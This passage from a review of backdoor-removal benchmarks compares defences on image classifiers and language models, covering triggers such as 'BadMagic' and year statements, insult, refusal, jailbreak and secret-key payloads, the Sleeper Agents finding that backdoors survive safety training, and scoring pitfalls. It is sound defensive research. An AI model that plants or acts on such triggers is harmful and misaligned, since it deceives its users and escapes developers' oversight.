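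Every attacked model was a PreAct-ResNet18 with a 10% poisoning ratio and a working backdoor. A defender could not have noticed the failures from clean accuracy, because fine-tuning lowered it by less than one point on average for each of the four attacks, about the same as for BadNets.

The next table covers seven methods and nine attacks. "Yes" means that the method reduced attack success to 5% or less in at least half of the victim models without ruining them. The rows are ordered by the victim models' clean accuracy before repair.

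| Attack | Victims' accuracy | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD | Neural Cleanse | ANP | I-BAU | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 84.6% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| WaNet | 90.1% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BPP | 91.1% | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BadNets | 91.6% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refool | 92.1% | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
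| Trojan | 93.3% | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LF | 93.4% | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Blended | 93.4% | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FTrojanNN | 93.5% | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

If a study tested only BadNets, all seven methods would seem to work, so the choice between them would depend on accuracy. Fine-pruning would look best because it raised the victims' accuracy by 0.2 points, while fine-tuning lowered it by 1.0, SAU by 1.4, I-BAU by 3.9 and ANP by 6.5. But fine-pruning failed against most of the other attacks. The perfect results in ANP's column are not quite comparable with the other methods' results, because ANP relied on the oracle rule for choosing the threshold.

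Fine-tuning worked against the four attacks whose backdoored models had the lowest clean accuracy and failed against the other five. This fits Wu and colleagues' explanation for one clean-label attack, that fine-tuning changes a model more if the model fits clean data poorly. But the pattern covers only nine attacks, and the BadNets and Refool models differed in clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The pattern also conflicts with a result from Xu and colleagues, whose change to the BadNets learning-rate schedule made the models less accurate but their backdoors harder to remove.

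Another possible explanation is sharpness, or how quickly a model's error on certain images grows when its weights change slightly. If the error on triggered images grows quickly, a little fine-tuning might break the backdoor. Wu and colleagues found high sharpness on triggered images for BadNets and WaNet, which fine-tuning removed, and low sharpness for LF and Trojan, which it did not. Two attacks do not fit this pattern. SIG had low sharpness but fine-tuning still removed it, and SSBA had high sharpness but was among the hardest to remove in Dunnett and colleagues' tests. Neither explanation is good enough to predict results for the other attacks from a test on BadNets.

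In Dunnett and colleagues' wider range of settings, results against BadNets varied greatly for most methods except FT-SAM and SAU, so even BadNets is not reliably easy to remove. Each BadNets result therefore needs a description of the victim and the clean data, even when the study also includes harder attacks.

### Where the benchmarks disagree

NAD is one of the best methods in Abad and colleagues' experiments but an average one in Dunnett and colleagues'. Much of this difference comes from the methods each study compared it with. Abad and colleagues did not include plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning, FT-SAM or SAU, and many of the defences they did include filter data or detect triggered inputs. NAD can outperform the defences they tested and still be no better than fine-tuning. In Xu and colleagues' table, NAD and fine-tuning succeeded and failed against exactly the same attacks.

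The datasets and scores also differed. Abad and colleagues based their praise for NAD on results from MNIST and CIFAR-100, which Dunnett and colleagues did not use. Dunnett and colleagues counted recovery of the correct labels and gave the defender as few as two images per class.

The results for I-BAU are harder to reconcile. It had the third-highest average DER, 0.94, in Xu and colleagues' nine-attack comparison, but it did worse than fine-tuning in Dunnett and colleagues' benchmark and badly damaged models in the benchmark by Abad and colleagues. Xu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 clean images, which is closer to the conditions under which researchers usually develop such methods. I-BAU may depend on those conditions more than other methods do. Running the same I-BAU code on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with several clean-data sizes could test this.

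Different implementations of the same method can also give different results. With the developers' code, RNP kept clean accuracy high in Dunnett and colleagues' tests but often left the backdoor in place. With BackdoorBench's code, it lowered the accuracy of Xu and colleagues' backdoored models by 35 to 79 points, depending on the attack, and still usually failed to remove the backdoor. The BackdoorBench version chooses its pruning threshold by attack success on test images, which may favour thresholds that badly damage the network. A results table labelled only "RNP" could refer to either version.

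The studies also report different effects of the poisoning ratio. In BackdoorBench, attack success after fine-tuning, fine-pruning or NAD usually rose and then fell as the ratio increased. Dunnett and colleagues found little effect for most methods, although attack success after FT-SAM changed considerably at low ratios. BackdoorBench plots each attack separately, on one dataset and network, at ratios from 0.1% to 10%. Dunnett and colleagues combined the results for all their attacks, datasets and networks, and their lowest ratio was 1%. Both findings could be correct, because a rise for one attack can cancel a fall for another when results are combined.

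Results for SAU are more consistent. It was one of the two best fine-tuning methods in Dunnett and colleagues' benchmark, and it had the highest average DER in Xu and colleagues' comparison, where it failed only against Refool. Both groups ran BackdoorBench's version, so their results are not fully independent. But they used different networks, datasets and amounts of clean data, so SAU's strong results are unlikely to be due to a lucky setting.

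### Means, medians, worst cases and ranks

A benchmark with thousands of results has to summarise them, and which method ranks first can depend on the summary chosen. Suppose two methods leave five attacks with these success rates.

| Method | Results | Mean | Median | Worst | Average rank | Results of 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 95% | 19.8% | 1% | 95% | 1.2 | 4 of 5 |
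| B | 6%, 6%, 6%, 6%, 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 1.8 | 0 of 5 |

Method A has a better median, a better average rank and more successes, while Method B has a better mean and worst case. If the attacker knows which method the defender uses and can choose the attack, A offers almost no protection.

The same thing happened in Xu and colleagues' comparison. Neural Cleanse removed most backdoors for six of the nine attacks and fine-tuning for only four, but fine-tuning had the higher average DER. I-BAU also succeeded against six attacks, and it ranked well above both on average DER. When Neural Cleanse fails to flag a class, it does nothing, so the attack stays at full strength and the average drops. I-BAU's failures were probably milder, with attack success much reduced but still above 5%.

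A few ruined models can skew the mean accuracy loss. SAU reduced accuracy by an average of 8.2 points against the Trojan attack, compared with 1.4 to 4.1 points against BadNets, Blended, LF, FTrojanNN and Refool. In one of the five Trojan runs, SAU damaged the model so badly that Xu and colleagues did not count the repair as a success, and that run probably accounts for much of the difference. A median would hide this failure, but a model's owner would want to know that one repair in five might destroy the model.

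A method's worst result depends on how many runs are counted. Dunnett and colleagues planned up to 8,640 runs for each method, and almost any method will fail badly at least once in that many. It is more informative to average the results for each attack and report the worst average. This shows whether a method has a consistent weakness that an attacker could exploit, and keeps one unlucky draw of clean images from deciding the result.

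Ranks put very different scores on a common scale, but they discard the size of the differences. In a wider version of their comparison, Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning and NPD, whose average ratings were 0.03 points apart on a scale of 100, swapped ranks after a change in how they calculated DER. Correcting the WaNet training schedule reversed 3 of the 28 pairs in the ranking of eight defences, but none of those three differences had been statistically reliable on the original victims. A ranking should include an interval for each position, or at least note which neighbouring methods the data cannot reliably distinguish.

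Summaries also depend on which results they include. In Dunnett and colleagues' overall figures, Neural Cleanse's median covers only CIFAR-10, the easiest of their datasets, while most methods' medians cover all three. The easier data makes its poor result stronger evidence against the method, but a good result would have been hard to interpret. Comparing two methods only on the settings that both completed avoids this problem, as long as the study also reports how often each method could not run.

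## Comparisons in language models

Researchers can score an image classifier's response to a triggered input by checking one label, because the classifier picks from a fixed list. A language model generates free-form text, so researchers must first decide what counts as the attacker's output, as clean data and as damage, and each choice can favour one removal method over another.

### Triggers and clean data in text

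The simplest trigger is a rare word. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of attacks and defences for language models. Its BadNets attack inserts the made-up word "BadMagic" at a random point in the prompt, and its Sleeper attack puts the phrase "Current year: 2024" at the start. Other attacks replace words with synonyms (LWS) or rewrite a sentence with an unusual structure (HiddenKiller).

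A topic can also be a trigger. The VPI attack was designed to activate when the conversation turns to a subject such as OpenAI. BackdoorLLM's version instead puts the fixed words "Discussing OpenAI" at the start of each instruction, so a good result against it does not show that a method can remove a backdoor triggered by a topic.

Tests that use only rare words as triggers favour defences that look for suspicious words. *Cut the Deadwood Out* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested Z-Def, which searches the training data for unusually strong links between words and labels. After Z-Def was applied to a sentiment classifier, attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time with rare words but 97.3% of the time with synonyms.

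Some image methods do not transfer directly to text. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU find a substitute trigger by gradually adjusting pixel values, but text consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words), which cannot be adjusted gradually. BEEAR, a method for language models, instead searches for a change to the numbers that represent the words inside the model that makes it behave harmfully.

Clean-data budgets are also harder to compare. BackdoorLLM's fine-tuning baseline uses 100 pairs of instructions and answers. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained for 20 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens each, or about 84 million tokens in total. An "example" can be one short question or several pages of text, so a budget counted only in examples favours whichever method uses longer ones.

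### Scoring open-ended output

Attacks with a fixed payload are the easiest to score. In one of Bouger and colleagues' attacks, the trigger makes the model write "MY NAME IS BOB", and they search the output for exactly those words. An exact search is quick and repeatable, but it can overstate how well a repair worked. If a trigger that used to produce "You are stupid!" now produces "You are a stupid person", measured attack success falls to zero even though the model still insults the user.

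Other behaviours need a classifier. Bouger and colleagues used a language detector for a trigger that switches the text to French, and a sentiment classifier for a trigger that makes the text negative. They also used the sentiment classifier to select the poisoned training examples, so their scores may partly reflect that classifier's quirks. They generated only 25 tokens per prompt, which was enough for these behaviours but would miss an attack that appears later in a long answer.

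Jailbreaking backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. To test whether such a backdoor has been removed, researchers must judge whether the model's answers are harmful, often using another language model. Counting every answer except a refusal as harmful gives better scores to methods that make the model refuse more, even if it also starts refusing harmless requests.

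Attack success can also be high without any backdoor. The table shows BackdoorLLM's average jailbreaking results over five attacks.

| Model | Backdoored, with trigger | Backdoored, without trigger | Original model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 89.8% | 10.3% | 15.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 88.9% | 57.6% | 83.2% |

The trigger adds 79 points on Llama but only 31 on Mistral, whose original version already complied with most harmful requests. If a paper reports only the first column, the two backdoored models look equally compromised. A method that fully restored the original Mistral would still leave "attack success" at 83% and would seem to have failed.

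### Measuring lost capability

MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, often replaces clean accuracy. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%. One of Bouger and colleagues' models, Gaperon-1B, scored 23.5% before they changed it, so MMLU could not have revealed any damage to that model.

The measured loss from removal also depends on which model is the reference. Qwen3-1.7B scored 60.3% on MMLU originally, 54.0% after Bouger and colleagues planted their backdoors, and between 53.7% and 54.0% after they removed one of them. The scores after removal were at most 0.3 points below the backdoored model's, but more than six points below the original's. Bouger and colleagues attribute the earlier drop to further training on web text, because a control run without triggers had a similar score. They also write that all their variants stayed within half a point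 of the original models, which is inconsistent with these scores.

BackdoorLLM measures quality by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. A model can predict text well and still have lost the ability to solve problems or follow instructions. Perplexity on a fixed text also does not depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words, so it cannot measure whether changing the temperature makes the answers worse.

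*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) also measured KL divergence, which here is the average change in the model's next-token probabilities on clean prompts. It compared each repaired model with the backdoored one, so a model left unchanged would get a perfect score of zero. Ordinary fine-tuning of a Gemma model produced a KL divergence of 0.54 but slightly raised its capability scores. Small edits, such as those made by the paper's method NEEDLE (0.03), therefore score better on this measure whether or not larger changes do harm.

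### Training on clean text alone

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in *Sleeper Agents* that planted backdoors could survive standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback. One backdoor made the model write harmful code when its prompt included a statement that the year was 2024. Developers therefore cannot rely on ordinary safety training to remove a backdoor, but the paper did not compare methods designed for removal.

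BackdoorLLM compared backdoor-removal methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat. In its refusal attacks, the trigger makes the model refuse a harmless request with a fixed sentence. The table gives averages over five triggers.

| Defence | What it used | Refusal: attack success left | Jailbreaking: attack success left | Perplexity (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.1% | 84.2% | 7.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 100 clean examples | 38.0% | 83.8% | 7.66 |
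| 4-bit quantisation | No data | 81.5% | 83.0% | 7.56 |
| Pruning | Wikipedia text | 27.2% | 85.7% | 11.93 |
| Temperature search | A different temperature for each task | 18.1% | 83.6% | 7.66 |
| CleanGen | A reference model | 0.1% | 42.2% | 7.66 |
| CROW | Clean data and default settings | 4.7% | 85.6% | 7.66 |

Quantisation stores the weights with less precision. CROW fine-tunes the model with a penalty that keeps the activations of neighbouring layers similar. CleanGen replaces suspicious tokens during generation without changing the weights, so it is not a removal method.

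The undefended jailbreaking rate here comes from BackdoorLLM's table of attacks. Its table of defences lists 96.1%, but its undefended figures for jailbreaking are identical to those for sentiment classification, a different task. That incorrect baseline makes every defence seem to help against jailbreaking, when only CleanGen makes a clear difference from the correct rate. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that refusal backdoors are easier to remove because the attacker's answer is always the same.

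The defences had different data budgets and tuning rules. Fine-tuning had one setting, while the temperature search tried values from 0 to 3 and kept 0.5 for jailbreaking and 3.0 for refusal. A defender who does not know the attack would not know which value to use. A temperature of 3.0 also makes word choice very random, so the model may fail to produce the attacker's sentence only because it no longer writes coherently.

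Training on more clean text does not necessarily help. As a control, Bouger and colleagues trained their backdoored Llama-3.1-8B for the same 20 steps on text without triggers, and attack success did not fall. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports a similar failure for a text retriever, a model that finds documents for a question-answering system. The answers' F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, was 54% on ordinary questions and 26% on triggered ones. After five epochs of training on 27,500 clean examples, the triggered score was still 25%.

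Xu and colleagues also ran a check on a language model. They call it exploratory, warn that its budgets would not be usable in deployment, and base no claim on it, so it cannot establish how much clean text a defender needs.

### What knowledge of the trigger adds

Kim and colleagues compared methods under more closely matched conditions. They planted six backdoors in each of two models with about 4 billion parameters, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, and ran every method on the same backdoored models. The triggers were "BadMagic" and a statement of the year. The payloads were an insult, a fixed refusal and a line of code containing a secret key, which appeared only when the user asked for code.

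| Method | Knows the trigger? | Attack success left, Gemma | Attack success left, Qwen | Capability lost, Gemma | Rise in harmful responses, Gemma (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | No | 69.3% | 65.4% | −0.8% | 1.4 |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% | −1.6% | 6.5 |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% | 14.8% | 19.8 |
| OSFT | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% | −0.7% | 6.0 |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 4.0 |

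A negative capability loss means that capability improved. BD-VAX trains several backdoored variants of the model to learn which components carry backdoors, then suppresses those components and fine-tunes the model. CROW was the best blind method on Gemma but was nearly useless on Qwen. It also reduced Gemma's capability, which suggests that BackdoorLLM may have missed a similar loss when it found almost no change in perplexity after CROW.

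OSFT is ordinary fine-tuning with the trigger added to each prompt and the correct answer left unchanged. It uses the same examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, as the fine-tuning baseline, so comparing the two shows what knowing the trigger adds. Average attack success fell from 69% to 29% on Gemma and from 65% to 30% on Qwen.

The averages combine very different results. OSFT left at most 1% attack success for every insult and refusal backdoor, but between 84% and 92% for the code backdoors, probably because Alpaca contains few requests for code and training therefore rarely activated them. Clean data for a language model thus has to cover the kind of task the attacker targeted, but a blind defender does not know which kind that is.

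NEEDLE does not train the model. It compares activations on triggered and ordinary prompts to find a "backdoor direction", b, and then edits the weights so that they cannot push activations that way. The direction overlaps with others that the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so NEEDLE protects four refusal directions, the columns of a matrix R. Its main edit to a weight matrix W is

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖², where u = (I − RRᵀ)b

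After this edit, bᵀW′ is zero and RᵀW′ equals RᵀW, so W′ produces no output along b and the same output as W along R. In a test on one Gemma backdoor, removing b without protecting R raised harmful responses by 14 points, compared with 6 for the full method.

NEEDLE had better data than OSFT for the code backdoors, because Kim and colleagues gave it coding prompts while OSFT had only Alpaca. Without the code backdoors, OSFT's average attack success would be 0.25% on Gemma and 0.5% on Qwen, lower than NEEDLE's 2.5% and 7.5%. A version of OSFT trained on coding prompts would make a fairer comparison. NEEDLE was still safer in the refusal attacks, where it raised harmful responses by 2 to 9 points and OSFT raised them by 12 to 19.

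Both methods use knowledge of the trigger, so they should be ranked separately from the other three. Someone who knows the trigger can also measure attack success and legitimately use that measurement to tune a method.

### Removing a known backdoor to weaken an unknown one

The method in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* works only if removing a planted backdoor also weakens the unknown one. Bouger and colleagues tested for this effect in six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. They used eight backdoors that switched the language, changed the sentiment, forced upper or lower case, or produced a fixed sentence. Each trigger was three unusual words.

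To remove a backdoor, the researchers added its trigger to 1% of the training texts and kept the normal continuation. On Llama-3.1-8B, this also suppressed some of the other backdoors. Removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor disabled the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor left it almost intact. The two fixed-sentence backdoors usually survived the removal of any other kind. Ordinary forgetting cannot explain why removing one backdoor suppressed others, because clean training without triggers had no such effect.

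Bouger and colleagues found that transfer was stronger when two removals changed the model's activations in similar ways. Across removal runs on Llama-3.1-8B, the average rank correlation between the difference in activations between the two removals and the remaining attack success was 0.93. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot use this measure to check a repair, because calculating it requires the trigger and a successful removal of its backdoor.

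All eight triggers had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any odd group of three words. When the researchers replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, although removing the emoji backdoor weakened the French one. The Gaperon results are closer to a defender's situation. Those models acquired their French and German backdoors during their original training, and removing a lower-case backdoor that the researchers added later weakened both.

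The study shows that transfer can happen, but it did not test rival methods. A higher learning rate or a larger share of triggered texts increased transfer. In a counterexample, *Backdoor in the Loop* planted a second backdoor in its text retriever and removed it, but the original backdoor survived.

### Replacing parts of the model

Other defences use a second model instead of more training. Guided module substitution (GMS), by Tong and colleagues, first replaces all the attention and feed-forward weight matrices in the suspect model with those of a spare model trained on a similar task. It then restores the suspect model's original matrices step by step, choosing the changes that best balance high accuracy with low attack success.

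GMS estimates these two scores by treating a random sample of the suspect training data as "clean" and the examples with the most confident predictions as "poisoned." It relies on data that may contain the trigger, so it is not blind removal in the sense used here.

The table shows results for RoBERTa-large, a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

| Model or defence | Attack success, rare words | Attack success, synonyms | Clean accuracy (rare-word attack) |
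|---|---|---|---|
| Never-poisoned model | 4.1% | 12.8% | 95.9% |
| Backdoored model | 100% | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| Spare model on its own | 7.4% | 10.8% | 89.1% |
| Weight averaging with one spare model | 84.4% | 58.8% | 94.8% |
| PURE | 0% | 0% | 50.9% |
| GMS | 4.5% | 9.7% | 91.6% |

GMS clearly beat weight averaging, but the test gave both methods only one spare model, and weight averaging was designed to combine several. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* also notes that weight averaging protects less well with fewer models. The resources a method uses therefore include the number of spare models as well as the number of clean examples.

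The spare model is also an important baseline, because a defender could discard the suspect model and use the spare one instead. This would lose only 2.5 points of accuracy compared with GMS. The repair was much more useful on a news-classification task, where GMS reached about 91% accuracy and the spare model only 70%.

Tong and colleagues ran the rival defences from their released code, but PURE, which prunes parts of the attention layers, worked on a smaller model and reduced the one in this comparison to guessing. They also tested GMS on Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen-2.5 models with 7 billion parameters. After GMS, attacks still succeeded between 3.5% and 16.4% of the time, but the table for these models includes no rival defences to compare with GMS. The task was still to classify reviews, so these results do not show how well GMS handles a model that writes long answers.

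### Which rules carry over

Language-model comparisons still need to test every method on the same backdoored models, confirm that each backdoor works, tune the methods without information a defender wouldn't have, and repeat the runs. They also need to include a matching model that was never poisoned and to set a minimum level of capability. The minimum is needed because PURE's 0% attack success came from a model that performed no better than guessing.

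Attack success needs a fuller definition for text. A paper has to state the payload, the scorer, the length of the output and the sampling temperature, and give the never-poisoned model's score on the same prompts. It also needs the false-activation rate:

false-activation rate = (untriggered prompts that produce the attacker's output) / (all untriggered prompts)

Kim and colleagues call this the accidental trigger rate. After NEEDLE repaired one Gemma model, the model still produced the insult for 3% of triggered prompts. The rate was also 3% for ordinary prompts, so the trigger no longer made a difference.

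Poorly designed training data can raise this rate before any repair. Kim and colleagues found that BackdoorLLM's refusal data often made models answer harmful requests with the attacker's refusal even when no trigger was present. They therefore added ordinary answers to harmless requests and normal refusals of harmful ones. They also trained the model to refuse harmful requests in its usual way when the trigger was present. Otherwise, some refusals would have come from the backdoor, and removing it would have looked like a loss of safety.

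Some text classifiers need a further test, because a repair can redirect a trigger to another label without disabling it. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) warns that gradient ascent, which trains a model to get known poisoned examples wrong, can do this. Lowering the probability of the attacker's label raises the probability of the others, and the trigger may come to favour one of them.

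With two classes, the usual scores can miss a repair that reverses the trigger's effect instead of removing it. Suppose a trigger makes the model label every film review "negative", and after the repair it makes the model label every review "positive". The standard test adds the trigger only to reviews that are truly positive, so attack success is 0% and recovery accuracy is 100%. The fault appears only when researchers also add the trigger to negative reviews, which the usual definition of attack success excludes.
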